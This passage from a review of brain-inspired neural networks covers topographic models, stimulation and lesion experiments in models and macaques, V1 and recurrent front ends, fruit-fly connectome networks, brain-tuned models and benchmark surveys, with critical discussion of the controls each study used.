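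They then reduced the height and width of each topographic layer's sheet in a language model, stored only the smaller version, and enlarged its outputs when the model ran. Shrinking these layers by 80 per cent cut the whole model by 19 per cent, from 125.6 million weights to 102.3 million. Models with a high spatial weight kept most of their performance, while the controls lost much more. The method does not work on convolutional networks, whose accuracy fell to zero.

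The pruning result is better evidence than the compression result that topography makes a network more compact. The compression test shrinks and enlarges each sheet, much as TopoLoss does during training, so the loss prepares the network for almost exactly this test. The compression saving is still useful to an engineer, but it is weak evidence that topography in general makes networks efficient. Pruning removes individual weights wherever they are, which the loss does not directly prepare the network for, but a pruned network needs less memory or time only if the software or hardware can skip the zeros.

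Energy use is closer to the biological argument, since short wiring is supposed to save energy. Lu and colleagues report that the All-TNN uses little energy, which they take as a sign that smooth maps have a metabolic benefit. A measurement by Truong and Hasson suggests a possible drawback, because units in their topographic networks were silent less often. In the ResNet-34, about 35 per cent of outputs were zero in the controls, compared with 18 per cent or less in the topographic versions. Every spike in a brain uses energy, so a layout that saves on wiring but keeps more neurons active would not necessarily use less energy overall.

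## Interventions, behaviour and new predictions

Recordings can show that a patch of cortex responds to faces, but not that an animal needs the patch to recognise faces. To find out, neuroscientists silence or stimulate the patch and see what changes. Researchers can run the same experiment on a topographic model and compare the results with those from people and monkeys. They have also used these models to predict behaviour and to look for brain regions that nobody has described.

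### Suppressing and driving a face region

AlKhamissi and colleagues intervened on Topo-Omni, their single-sheet model of vision, hearing and language. Each layer's activity passes through the simulated sheet before reaching the next layer, so a change made on the sheet affects all later processing.

They began by working out a "face direction" for the units they wanted to change:

*v* = average response to faces − average response to all other categories

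Adding a multiple of *v* to the units' activity pushes it towards the pattern that faces normally produce, whatever the input, and subtracting a multiple pushes it away. The method is adapted from contrastive activation addition, a technique for steering language models.

When AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the top 10 per cent of face-selective units in the vision section, face identification fell almost to zero, while accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects was largely preserved. Suppressing the units for those other categories lowered face identification only modestly. They also stimulated between 5 and 30 per cent of the face-selective units, and at 15 per cent the model labelled nearly every stimulus a face. Stimulating the body, scene and object regions had similar but much weaker effects.

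They conclude that the face units are necessary and sufficient for face perception in the model. The results fit that conclusion, but the intervention shifts the units' activity along the direction that separates faces from everything else, so a large effect on faces is to be expected. Setting the units to zero, or to their average activity, would be closer to a lesion.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also do not control for topography. They do not report the same interventions on the network trained without the spatial loss, whose face-selective units are scattered. The interventions would probably work there too, because adding *v* to a set of units does not depend on where the units are.

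The closest human parallel to the suppression experiment is transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a magnetic pulse through the skull briefly disrupts the tissue beneath. In 2009 Pitcher and colleagues used TMS to show that separate areas support the perception of faces, bodies and objects. TMS disrupts an area only partly, whereas suppression almost entirely removed the model's ability to identify faces. Permanent brain damage can cause prosopagnosia, an inability to recognise familiar faces. This differs from the model's deficit because people with prosopagnosia usually still know that they are looking at a face, while the model lost the ability to tell faces from other categories.

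*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from 2017 that is a good comparison for the driving experiment. Surgeons had placed 188 electrodes on the brain of a 26-year-old man to find the source of his epileptic seizures. Stimulating a face-selective region made him see illusory faces on top of whatever he was looking at, and stimulating colour-selective sites made him see rainbows. He still saw the object along with the face, whereas the model labelled the object a face, and we can't tell from a single label whether the model still represented the object as well.

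### Simulating the spread of an intervention

Layout matters more when the intervention is physical. An electrode affects all the tissue around its tip, so its effect on perception depends on what the neighbouring neurons do. A standard network gives no way to work out which units an electrode would reach. Margalit and colleagues used the TDANN to simulate stimulation devices that differed in precision and cortical coverage, as a proof of principle for designing visual prostheses.

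Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects*, compared such simulations with real experiments. They wrote rules for how three interventions change neural activity at each distance from the intervention site: microstimulation, which passes a small current through an electrode; muscimol, a drug that silences neurons; and optogenetic suppression, which uses light to silence genetically modified neurons. They based these rules on measurements of neurons and did not adjust them to fit behaviour.

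For microstimulation, Mehrer and colleagues give the rule as

Δ*r* = min(*r*₀ + *γf*, *r*ₘₐₓ) × exp(−*d*/*L*)

where Δ*r* is the change in a unit's firing rate and *d* is its distance from the electrode. The baseline rate *r*₀ is 30 spikes per second, *f* is the number of pulses per second, *γ* sets how strongly the pulses raise the rate, and *r*ₘₐₓ caps the result at 200. The length *L* grows with the current. At a distance of *L* the effect is 37 per cent of its value at the tip, and at 2*L* it is 14 per cent. In this rule a stronger current reaches more tissue but does not increase the effect at the tip.

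Schrimpf and colleagues tried to reproduce five findings from four monkey studies. Two involved judging the sex of a face, one under muscimol and the other under optogenetic suppression. A third involved sorting objects under muscimol, and the last two involved classifying and identifying faces under microstimulation. A model passed a test if it reproduced the study's main qualitative claim. The topographic model passed all five tests, and a model with randomly placed units passed one.

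This is good evidence that clustering matters for predicting local interventions. If units are placed at random, every small area contains a mixture of preferences, so disturbing it affects all categories about equally. But the tests check only the direction of each effect, not its size, and cover only images in the visual field opposite the treated hemisphere. The random-layout baseline was also trained on categorisation alone, so its units may differ in what they respond to as well as where they are. A self-organizing map fitted to an ordinary network also has clusters and might pass the same tests.

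### Choosing where to stimulate a monkey's brain

Predicting new results is harder than reproducing known ones. Mehrer and colleagues used TDANNs to plan stimulation experiments in two macaques, with visual prostheses as the long-term goal. Current prototypes stimulate early visual cortex, where surgeons can use the retinotopic map to predict where in the visual field each electrode will produce a spot of light. Patterns of spots can form simple shapes and letters. Stimulating IT might produce whole objects, but retinotopy is much less useful for predicting the effects of stimulation there.

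The procedure had six steps:

1. Show the monkey 4,000 computer-generated images and record the responses of the electrodes in IT.
2. From 43 trained TDANNs, choose those whose deepest layer best predicts the recordings by regression.
3. Move and rotate a simulated array of 64 electrodes over the model's sheet until its responses match the real array's as closely as possible.
4. For each candidate electrode, generate sequences of seven images that should change the activity at that site in steps, from well below average to well above it, while leaving the other sites alone.
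5. Simulate stimulation at the matching place in the model, and choose the combinations of electrode and image sequence with the largest predicted effect.
6. Test those combinations in the monkey.

On each trial, the monkey saw one of the seven images for a fifth of a second. It then saw the two images from the ends of the sequence and looked towards the one that seemed more similar to the image it had just seen. On a random half of the trials, one electrode delivered a current of 50 microamperes. If the stimulation worked as intended, the current would make the monkey more likely to choose the image that normally excites the site.

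| | Average shift in choices | Correlation between predicted and actual shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, monkey 1 | not significant | 0.58 |
| Experiment 1, monkey 2 | not significant | 0.53 |
| Experiment 2, monkey 1 | significant (*p* = 0.043) | 0.09, not significant |

In experiment 1, the model predicted fairly well which combinations would have larger effects, although it overestimated their size. Stimulation did not reliably push the monkeys' choices in the intended direction. In experiment 2, where candidate electrodes could be closer together, stimulation did shift the choices, but the model could no longer predict where the shift would be larger. The final paper reports only that the correlation in experiment 2 was not significant. The figure of 0.09 comes from the 2025 preprint by Mehrer and colleagues.

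The team thinks the correlation disappeared mainly because the implants had deteriorated. In the four months between the experiments, 72 per cent of monkey 1's recording channels became significantly less reliable. Another possible reason is the small sample. Experiment 2 had only nine sites, so its result is consistent with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7, a range that includes both values from experiment 1. The second monkey's implant had deteriorated too far for experiment 2, and both implants have since been removed, so the team cannot repeat the tests in these animals.

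The shift in experiment 2 is weak evidence for the model in any case. The image sequences came from the monkey's own recordings, so each was already matched to what its site responds to. Stimulating such a site might bias the monkey's choices whichever site the model recommended. To rule this out, Mehrer and colleagues would need to compare the recommended combinations with random ones, which they list as future work. Only experiment 1 supports the model's ranking of the combinations, which was its distinctive contribution.

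It is also unclear how much topography contributed. An otherwise identical network without the spatial loss predicted monkey 1's recordings about as well as the TDANN did. The method needs some layout because it simulates current spreading across a sheet, but Mehrer and colleagues did not compare the TDANN's layout with any other. They leave "the relevance of topography in the first place" for future work.

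Finally, they used image generators to illustrate how the simulated stimulation might change perception. Stimulating a face-selective site turned a cat's tail into a second face, much like the illusory faces the epilepsy patient described. That simulation used 1,000 microamperes, twenty times the current in the monkey experiments. The pictures show how a generator translates the model's altered activity into images, and there are no monkey or human reports to check them against.

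### Where people recognise objects best

A topographic model can also predict behaviour without any intervention. People recognise an object more easily when it appears where they are used to seeing it. A convolutional network shares weights across locations, which limits how well it can learn this bias, but different parts of the All-TNN's sheet can specialise in whatever usually appears there.

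Lu and colleagues measured this effect in 30 people. They cut 80 objects out of photographs, five from each of 16 categories, and showed each one for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 positions on a grid. A patterned mask followed, and the participant picked one of the 16 category names. From these answers, they mapped how accurately people recognised each category at each position. They made the same maps for ten All-TNNs and ten convolutional networks, then compared them with how often each category occurs at each position in COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs.

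The correlation between accuracy and usual position was 0.56 for people, 0.45 for the All-TNNs and 0.23 for the convolutional networks. People and All-TNNs also showed a larger accuracy gap between their best and worst positions for objects that nearly always appear in the same part of a photograph, while the convolutional networks showed no significant relationship. This second result is less certain because it comes from only 16 categories and the confidence intervals for people and All-TNNs barely exclude zero.

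These figures compare each system with the photographs, not directly with people. Two systems could follow the photographs equally well and still make different errors. In the 2025 published version, Lu and colleagues report that All-TNNs match the human data significantly better than the control models.

The comparison in the 2023 version does not show that the smooth map is responsible, because unshared weights alone would let a network learn that aeroplanes, for example, tend to be near the top of a picture. Separating the two explanations requires a control with unshared weights and no spatial loss. Lu and colleagues had such a control but left it out of the behavioural tests because it had no meaningful topography.

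A further experiment lesioned the All-TNN's first layer, where orientation preferences vary more near the centre of the sheet than near the edge. Removing half the units in the varied regions cut accuracy to 58 per cent of its normal level, but removing half in the uniform regions cut it only to 91 per cent. The control networks showed no such difference.

Lu and colleagues take this as further support for their comparison with cortical magnification. However, their measure of variety also picks out the centre of the image, where photographers usually place the main object. The controls are equally varied everywhere, so lesions guided by variety would not target their centres. Removing central units from the controls would show whether the damage comes from losing varied features or just from losing the centre of the image.

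### Searching for unknown regions

AlKhamissi and colleagues also used Topo-Omni to look for selective regions that neuroscientists had not described. They used Spacetop, a public dataset that includes fMRI from 83 people who watched a full set of short films. They cut the films into two-second segments and used a separate AI model to group the segments by meaning. The procedure split a group into smaller ones only when Topo-Omni's units responded more selectively to the smaller groups. This produced 14 groups. For each group, the researchers tested whether any part of the human cortex responded more to its segments than to the rest.

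One group was faces, which served as a check that the method could find something already known. People's brains responded selectively to faces, though not exactly where the usual face area lies. Two other groups, animals (such as snakes, birds and monkeys) and natural landscapes (such as beaches and mountains), appear to be new. Both activated prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, mostly on the right side.

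AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that these findings come from one dataset and one analysis pipeline, with no causal test in people. They suggest repeating the work with new films and participants, then disrupting the regions with TMS.

A more basic problem is that all 135 animal segments came from a single film, and all 105 landscape segments came from another, about mountain biking. Any other difference between the films, such as their music, their pace or how exciting they were, could produce the same difference in brain activity. This is a serious possibility because the difference was found in prefrontal cortex, which is involved in attention, emotion and many other functions. Showing animals and landscapes in many different films would separate the effect of the content from the effect of a particular film.

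The fMRI results also test only part of the model's prediction. Topo-Omni's sheet has no area that corresponds to prefrontal cortex, so it could predict that a selective region exists but not where to find it. The search doesn't depend on topography either, because the grouping came from another model and the score for each split was the median selectivity across units, which ignores their positions. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a version of Topo-Omni without topography could be used instead.

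### What a map adds to interpretability

Topography could aid interpretability because a compact region is easy to see and target. AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that researchers can then treat a region as a unit, as they would in a brain, and try an experiment in the model before running it on a person or an animal. The results of Schrimpf and colleagues support this use, because predicting the effect of an electrode or a drug requires a spatial layout.

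The case is weaker when the aim is to understand the network itself. A surgeon needs the target neurons to be close together, but a programmer can change scattered units as easily as adjacent ones. A 2025 study by AlKhamissi and others used a neuroscience localizer to find language-selective units in ordinary language models. Switching off these units impaired the models' language abilities far more than switching off randomly chosen units.

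An unexpected cluster on a map could still prompt someone to ask what its units do, whereas a localizer finds only the kind of selectivity it was designed to test. But standard statistical methods can also group units that respond alike, wherever they are on the sheet. A smooth patch can appear even for a contrast that matters little in the network, as with nouns and verbs in the Topoformer.

Maps of responses also give researchers little information about how a network computes its answers. To understand this, researchers need to know which units influence which others, and a wiring penalty is better suited to showing this than a loss on responses. In 2023, Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced brain-inspired modular training, which uses a distance penalty like that of Jacobs and Jordan and also swaps units during training when this shortens the wiring. On small tasks, such as calculating simple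 formulas, the connections in the trained networks were so few and so short that a person could see the separate modules in a drawing of the network.

Later that year, Liu, Khona, Fiete and Tegmark applied the method to a recurrent network (one whose units feed back into one another) trained on simple cognitive tasks. Units with similar functions ended up close together and connected to one another. These networks were tiny compared with a modern language model, whose wiring diagram would have far too many connections to read by eye even if it were sparse.

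## Other brain-derived constraints and training on recordings

Besides topography, researchers have built other properties of the brain into networks, including the filters of early vision, connections that loop back, and the complete wiring diagram of an insect. Some also train networks on neural recordings, which changes what we can conclude from a match with the brain.

### A fixed model of V1

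In 2020 Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced VOneNet, a convolutional network whose first layer is a fixed model of V1. The layer contains Gabor filters, which are striped patches that fade towards their edges. The filters' orientations, stripe widths and sizes follow distributions measured in monkeys. Their outputs pass through functions that imitate simple cells, which respond to a stripe in one exact position, and complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. The layer also adds random noise that grows with the response, as it does in real neurons. Training changes only the later layers.

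The control is the same network with an ordinary first layer. VOneNet was more accurate than this control on adversarial images and on photographs with noise, blur and other common damage. Later studies have tested how large the benefit is and whether it depends on copying V1.

In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) put the V1 layer in front of two standard networks. They also built a layer that imitates the retina and the relay station between the eye and the cortex, mainly by adjusting for local brightness and contrast. They trained four copies of each model on small photographs and tested them on 75 types of damage. The table gives the relative gain in accuracy on damaged images, so a gain of 10 per cent would raise accuracy from 30 to 33 per cent.

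| Added front end | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (VOneNet) | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Retina | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Retina, then V1 | 18.1% | 20.7% |

The V1 layer's benefit depends heavily on the network that follows it, while the retinal layer helps both networks about equally. The combined version lost about 4 per cent of its accuracy on undamaged images. Engineers have long adjusted images for brightness and contrast without copying the retina, so a control with ordinary contrast adjustment would show how much the biological detail adds.

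Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, used a closer control. They compared two V1 layers without the noise. In one, the filters' properties followed the distributions measured in monkeys. In the other, each property varied evenly and independently over the same range. The first layer raised accuracy on damaged images by 7.85 per cent over an ordinary ResNet-18. The second scored 8.72 per cent below the first, which puts it slightly below the ordinary network.

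V1-like filters were therefore not enough on their own. Sampling evenly produces many small filters tuned to very fine stripes, a combination that is rare in monkeys, and these filters give the strongest responses. But the experiment shows only that one alternative to the monkey distributions is worse, which is a weaker claim than the "necessary" in the title. A designer could also leave out the small, fine-stripe filters without measuring any neurons.

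*Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2023) challenges the suggestion from the 2020 tests that VOneNet could rival adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial images. Su and Kempe point out that the attacks in those tests were only a sixteenth of the standard strength. They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 at full strength, with an attack that takes 20 steps and can change each pixel by up to 8/255. They also tried replacing the V1 layer with a wavelet transform, which splits an image into patterns of different sizes, followed by plain random noise.

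| Network | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| V1 layer with neuron-like noise | 58.7% | 9.5% |
| V1 layer without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% |
| Wavelets with plain noise | 56.3% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary network, adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% |

The V1 layer gives some protection, but only with the noise, and a front end that uses no biological data does better. Su and Kempe also ran AutoAttack, which is meant to be a harder test, but the V1 network's accuracy was higher, at 27.6 per cent. A stronger attack should not raise accuracy, so the noise probably interfered with AutoAttack, and the lower figure is safer to rely on. They used tiny images and a three-layer network, so the V1 layer might do better in the larger networks it was designed for.

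The benefit also depends on the type of damage to the image. According to the 2024 survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, removing the V1 layer's filters for fine detail makes a network easier to attack but better at recognising blurred images.

### Recurrence

In *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019) built CORnet-S, a network that imitates the recurrent connections of the cortex. It has one block of layers each for V1, V2, V4 and IT. The V2 and IT blocks run twice and the V4 block runs four times, with the output of each pass fed into the next. The network has no connections from later areas back to earlier ones.

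CORnet-S had the highest Brain-Score of its time, 0.471, and was 73.1 per cent accurate on ImageNet with only 15 layers. When Kubilius and colleagues changed one feature of the design at a time, having at least a few recurrent steps mattered most to the score. But extra steps also add computation. Comparing CORnet-S with a network that has the same number of steps but new weights at each one would show whether reusing the units matters.

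The score is partly a result of selection. Kubilius and colleagues tried hundreds of architectures before settling on this type, and they kept the version of CORnet-S from the point in training where its Brain-Score was highest, although its ImageNet accuracy later rose to 74.4 per cent. The overall score also included a test of whether images that take longer to resolve in monkey IT also take longer in the model. CORnet-S scored 0.25 on this test, and all feedforward networks (those without recurrence) scored 0 because their responses do not change over time. The overall score was the average of four tests, so this one gave CORnet-S a lead of 0.06. CORnet-S was still among the top models without it.

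Newer recordings strengthen the case for modelling time. In *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) analysed activity from two macaques that saw 1,000 photographs from 100 categories. For the animal in the main analysis, a linear classifier given IT's average activity between 70 and 170 milliseconds identified the category with 24.6 per cent accuracy. A small recurrent network given the activity in 20 successive steps, from 50 to 240 milliseconds, reached 42.5 per cent. The same network reached only 25.4 per cent when given the average, so the improvement did not come from a more powerful classifier. With the steps in shuffled order, it reached 30 per cent.

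Brain-Score's original IT test averages activity over the same 70 to 170 milliseconds, so it discards information present in the cortex. This is a reason to build models whose responses change over time, but Anthes and colleagues did not test whether recurrent models match the recordings better. A feedforward circuit with unequal delays could also produce activity that changes over time.

A network built from brain-like parts is not necessarily more brain-like overall. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) examines the path a network's responses follow from one video frame to the next. Human vision appears to straighten the corresponding path, which may make the next frame easier to predict. In a network with a V1 front end and a CORnet-S body, the front end reduced the curvature, but later layers increased it again. Adversarial training, which is biologically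 implausible, produced straighter paths than the brain-inspired designs.

### Recurrent networks in physical space

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) combined recurrence with a wiring cost in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*. They gave the units of small recurrent networks fixed places in a three-dimensional box. The networks learned to remember a goal and then choose the move that led towards it. The objective was

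total loss = task loss + *γ* Σ |*w*ᵢⱼ| *d*ᵢⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ

This is Jacobs and Jordan's distance penalty with one more term. The new term, *c*ᵢⱼ, is communicability, an estimate of how easily signals can travel between two units over all possible routes. The spatial weight is *γ*.

The controls had an ordinary penalty on weight size, which also removes connections but does not depend on the units' positions. The embedded networks had more distinct modules than the controls, and units with similar roles were near one another. Many units responded to mixtures of task variables, as neurons in the frontal cortex do, and the networks solved the task with less activity.

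One constraint produced all these features, which is impressive because neuroscientists had mostly studied them separately. But these are general features of brains, and the study did not compare the networks with recordings from animals doing the same task. Any penalty on distance is also likely to produce modules, as *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* later found.

### The fruit fly's wiring diagram

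A more literal approach is to copy an animal's connectome, the map of its neurons and the connections between them. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) used the connectome of one male fruit fly as a recurrent network, with 166,700 neurons and about 25.6 million connections. Training could change the strength of each connection but not add new ones. The network does not use the measured strengths or specify which connections excite and which inhibit.

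One task was to add two numbers whose sum was at most 100. Randomly chosen groups of neurons received the digits, and other groups gave the answer after 64 rounds of signalling. The test used 792 sums that did not appear in the training data, even with the two numbers swapped.

For the control, an algorithm repeatedly picked two of the fly's connections, *a*→*b* and *c*→*d*, and replaced them with *a*→*d* and *c*→*b*. After five swaps per connection, only 0.6 per cent of the original connections remained, but every neuron still had as many incoming and outgoing connections as before.

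The real wiring averaged 92.77 per cent on the unseen sums over four training runs, which scored 97.2, 96.0, 99.1 and 78.8 per cent. The rewired graphs averaged 67.93 per cent over eight runs on three graphs, all between 63.6 and 72.5 per cent. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few runs, but the worst run on the real wiring scored higher than the best run on a rewired graph.

In a second task, the networks had to match simple English descriptions to sequences of simulated touches, tastes and movements on the fly's legs. The real wiring scored 71.4 per cent, while 20 rewired graphs averaged 46.6 per cent and reached at most 58.9 per cent. The advantage persisted when Cho and colleagues attached the word inputs and outputs to different neurons. It was 26 points for the arrangement they had used while developing the method and between 12 and 16 points for the other three, so tuning may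 have inflated the main result.

### What rewiring leaves unchanged

The rewired graphs show that the number of connections per neuron does not explain the advantage, but they do not isolate the wiring pattern that does, because rewiring changed at least two properties at once. It reduced the share of connections with a partner running in the opposite direction from 29.9 per cent in the fly to about 0.5 per cent. It also shortened the average shortest route from the sensory neurons to an output neuron from 2.55 connections to 1.38.

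The two-way connections are a good candidate because they form short loops, which could help a network hold information from one step to the next. A random graph with the same share of two-way connections would test this, and it might do as well as the fly's graph. The addition task attached its inputs and outputs to random neurons instead of the fly's sensory pathways, which makes a general property like this a more likely explanation. Cho and colleagues used the same learning rate and signal strength for every graph, and tuning them for each one might reduce the gap.

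Other studies of fly wiring differ on whether it helps. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, by Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a network with the fly's wiring was faster than a rewired version at learning to control a simulated fly. In the hardest turns, its angle error was 8.29, compared with 13.55 for the rewired version.

In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) found that the apparent advantage of the fly visual system's wiring over a random graph disappeared under better controls. The networks had to report the direction of a moving edge. After five training steps, the loss was 0.514 for the real wiring and 0.698 for the random graph, but both networks had started from weights already trained on the real wiring. When both started from the same random initialization, the difference in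 loss vanished. The network with the real wiring still had slightly lower activity than the random one, but not lower than a network with a rewired graph that kept each neuron's number of connections.

This is a good warning about starting weights but weak evidence against the fly's wiring. Dhiman made only 0.17 swaps per connection, so at least two-thirds of the original connections remained. The networks also trained for no more than ten steps. If the loss averages the error over the answer's two coordinates, as is usual, a network that always answered zero would score 0.5. The two networks in the final comparison had losses of 0.516 and 0.517, so they probably hadn't learned the task.

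In a much smaller circuit, the fly's internal compass, the result depends on the task. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) summarises Yad's earlier experiment with 434 neurons. The real wiring held a heading more accurately than 24 of 30 rewired circuits with the same number of connections per neuron, a difference that could easily be chance. When the circuit had to update its heading from a turning signal sent equally to all the relevant neurons, all 30 rewired circuits did better than the real one.

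In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) tested the wiring-cost argument directly. They joined a model of the fly's eye to a connectome of 139,255 neurons and trained it to tell circles from stars and to judge which of two colours had more dots. A graph with freely rewired connections performed better than the real wiring (70 per cent against 64 per cent on shapes), but it needed far more wire.

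One of the study's controls contradicts the abstract's conclusion that the real wiring is consistently more accurate "at matched wiring cost". Correig-Fraga and colleagues removed connections from the freely rewired graph until its total wiring equalled the fly's, and it still did better than the fly's wiring on both tasks. The real wiring outperformed only the graphs that also kept its mixture of short and long connections. Each control was a single graph, so chance could also have affected the ranking.

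The models had only three rounds of signalling, which favours graphs with long connections because signals cross such graphs quickly. Cho and colleagues allowed 64 rounds for addition, where long connections would help much less. The measure of wiring is also rough because it uses the distance between cell bodies, which in insects lie around the edge of the brain, away from most of the synapses.

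Fly wiring has not made networks more robust either. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether FlyNet, a model of the fly's motion-detecting circuit, could predict if an approaching object would hit the viewer. Two controls had similar units but not the detailed wiring, and both were more robust than FlyNet to almost every type of altered video. FlyNet needed about a quarter of the computation of the larger control, but the other control had as few connections as FlyNet and needed equally little computation. The lower computation therefore seems to come from the small number of connections rather than their arrangement. The study trained only one network of each type, and FlyNet had 734 adjustable values while the control with equally few connections had 1.5 million, so the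 wiring was not the only difference.

### Recordings as part of the objective

All the networks so far learned from a task, with some property of the brain built in. Researchers can instead add neural recordings to the training objective:

total loss = task loss + *β* × neural loss

The neural loss is low when the network's responses match the recorded ones, and *β* sets how much this counts.

The two practices provide different evidence. A built-in property can be tested on data that had no part in the design, so the test can fail. For example, when a moving pattern switches between light and dark from frame to frame, flies and people see it move backwards. Garcia-Duran and colleagues showed FlyNet approaching objects with this switching contrast, and its collision estimate fell sharply at each switch. FlyNet had trained on ordinary film without the illusion. The result supports FlyNet as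 an account of how flies detect motion, although any detector that compares neighbouring points over time would probably make the same error.

If a network is trained on recordings, a better match with those recordings only confirms that the training worked. Some designs fall between using brain-derived constraints and training on recordings. VOneNet's filters come from V1 data, so a good match with V1 is partly built in, unlike its robustness to blur. Kubilius and colleagues never trained CORnet-S on neural data, but they chose it by its score on such data.

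Before attributing a gain to the brain recordings, researchers need to test the fitted network on new stimuli, because it may have memorized the response to each image. They also need to test on new subjects, because one animal's recordings include quirks of that animal and its electrodes. Finally, they need to control for the extra training. One control pairs each image with the response to a different image, which preserves the overall statistics of the recordings but removes the link between each response and its image. Another replaces the recordings with a different network's responses to the same images, which tests whether any rich description of the images would help as much.

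### Vision models fitted to recordings

Early studies found that training on neural recordings made networks more robust. In 2019 Li and colleagues trained networks to classify images while also matching which pairs of images evoked similar responses in the visual cortex of mice. These networks coped better with noisy images than ordinary networks and control versions did. (*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) mistakenly describes the recordings as human.) In 2021 Safarani and colleagues trained a network to classify photographs and predict the responses of macaque V1 neurons at the same time. It became more robust to distortions it had not seen in training. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* notes that the network also relied more on the important parts of an image and less on noise.

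In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, Dapello and colleagues (2023) recorded from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, at the other end of the ventral stream, in six macaques. They fine-tuned networks to match how similarly the neurons responded to different images, while keeping the networks accurate at recognising objects. They then checked the match on animals left out of the training and on a second set of images with a different style.

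The networks that matched IT better also made errors more like people's and were harder to fool with adversarial images. These gains carried over to the new style of image but not to object categories missing from the IT training set. A generally more brain-like way of seeing should help with unfamiliar objects too, so the networks may instead have learned something useful about the particular objects in the recordings. More varied recordings would help separate the two explanations.

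### Language and speech models fitted to recordings

Work on language has mostly used fMRI from people reading or listening to stories. In 2025 Negi and colleagues fine-tuned language models on recordings from people who read stories in both English and Chinese. The tuned models predicted brain responses better than the originals and did better on most language tasks, including tasks in languages the readers did not speak fluently. The tuned models also had extra training on the stories, so comparing them with the originals can't establish how much of the improvement came from the brain data.

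Also in 2025, Vattikonda and colleagues tuned a speech model, WavLM, to predict responses across the whole cortex. Its predictions improved on average, including for people whose data had not been used in the tuning, but they got worse in auditory cortex, where the sounds themselves matter most. Tuning on auditory cortex alone reversed that loss and kept most of the gains elsewhere.

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2025) used stronger controls in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*. Speech models often predict brain responses from the sound of words rather than their meaning. After tuning on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, three families of speech model were better at predicting new recordings from language areas, relied less on low-level sound, and improved on several language tasks.

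One set of control models was trained on shuffled recordings, another continued ordinary training on the story audio, and a third learned to match the responses of a larger speech model. The models tuned on real recordings generally did better than these controls, which is good evidence that the recordings themselves helped. In a later 2025 study, Moussa and Toneva tuned models on recordings from several people at once. These models then needed only about a fifth as much fMRI data from a new person to predict that person's responses as well as before.

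## Scoring many models on the same brain data

A survey scores dozens or hundreds of finished networks on the same recordings and looks for properties that go with a high score. It covers many more designs than a single controlled experiment, which changes one thing about a network and measures the effect. In surveys, however, networks with little in common often score about the same.

### Different designs, similar scores

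In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, Storrs and colleagues (2021) compared nine network architectures with fMRI responses in human inferior temporal cortex to 62 pictures of objects. All nine predicted the responses well after they had been trained and their features had been fitted to the brain data.

Different networks can also fail to match the brain in similar ways. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, used RSA to compare 14 convolutional networks with human fMRI data. The networks could fully match how lower visual areas represent real objects, but not how higher areas do. When the objects were artificial, the networks did not fully match either level. The results were similar across architectures and training, and recurrent processing made no difference.

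Later surveys added networks without convolution. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models*, a workshop paper from 2021, scored 72 networks on fMRI from 16 regions of the human visual system. Some were transformers and some were MLP-mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. Even these large differences in architecture had very little effect on the scores. Conwell and colleagues extended this work in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (2024). According to Höfling and colleagues, Conwell's group again found that very different architectures could score alike, and that the variety of images a network had trained on influenced its score most consistently.

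### Forty-seven models and ten brains

Höfling and colleagues scored 47 image and video models against fMRI data from ten people who had watched 1,102 three-second video clips. They fit the regressions on 1,000 clips, each shown three times, and tested them on the other 102, each shown ten times. The scores covered 19 visual areas and used both linear predictivity and RSA.

The table gives the scores of seven of these models in V4. The first column of scores is the share of variance that a regression explained. The second is the RSA score divided by the average RSA score between pairs of people.

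| Model | Trained to | Linear predictivity | RSA, relative to another brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (giant) | predict hidden parts of videos | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | match pictures with captions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| VGGT | work out the 3D layout of a scene | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | label ImageNet photographs | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| ConvNeXt-large | label ImageNet photographs | 0.19 | 0.27 |
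| ResNet-50 (Taskonomy) | label objects in indoor scenes | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| TimeSformer | label actions in videos | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The top three models differ in training data, objective and architecture, yet their regression scores are almost the same. V-JEPA 2 had the best average across all areas on both measures, but in most areas several models were effectively equivalent to the best.

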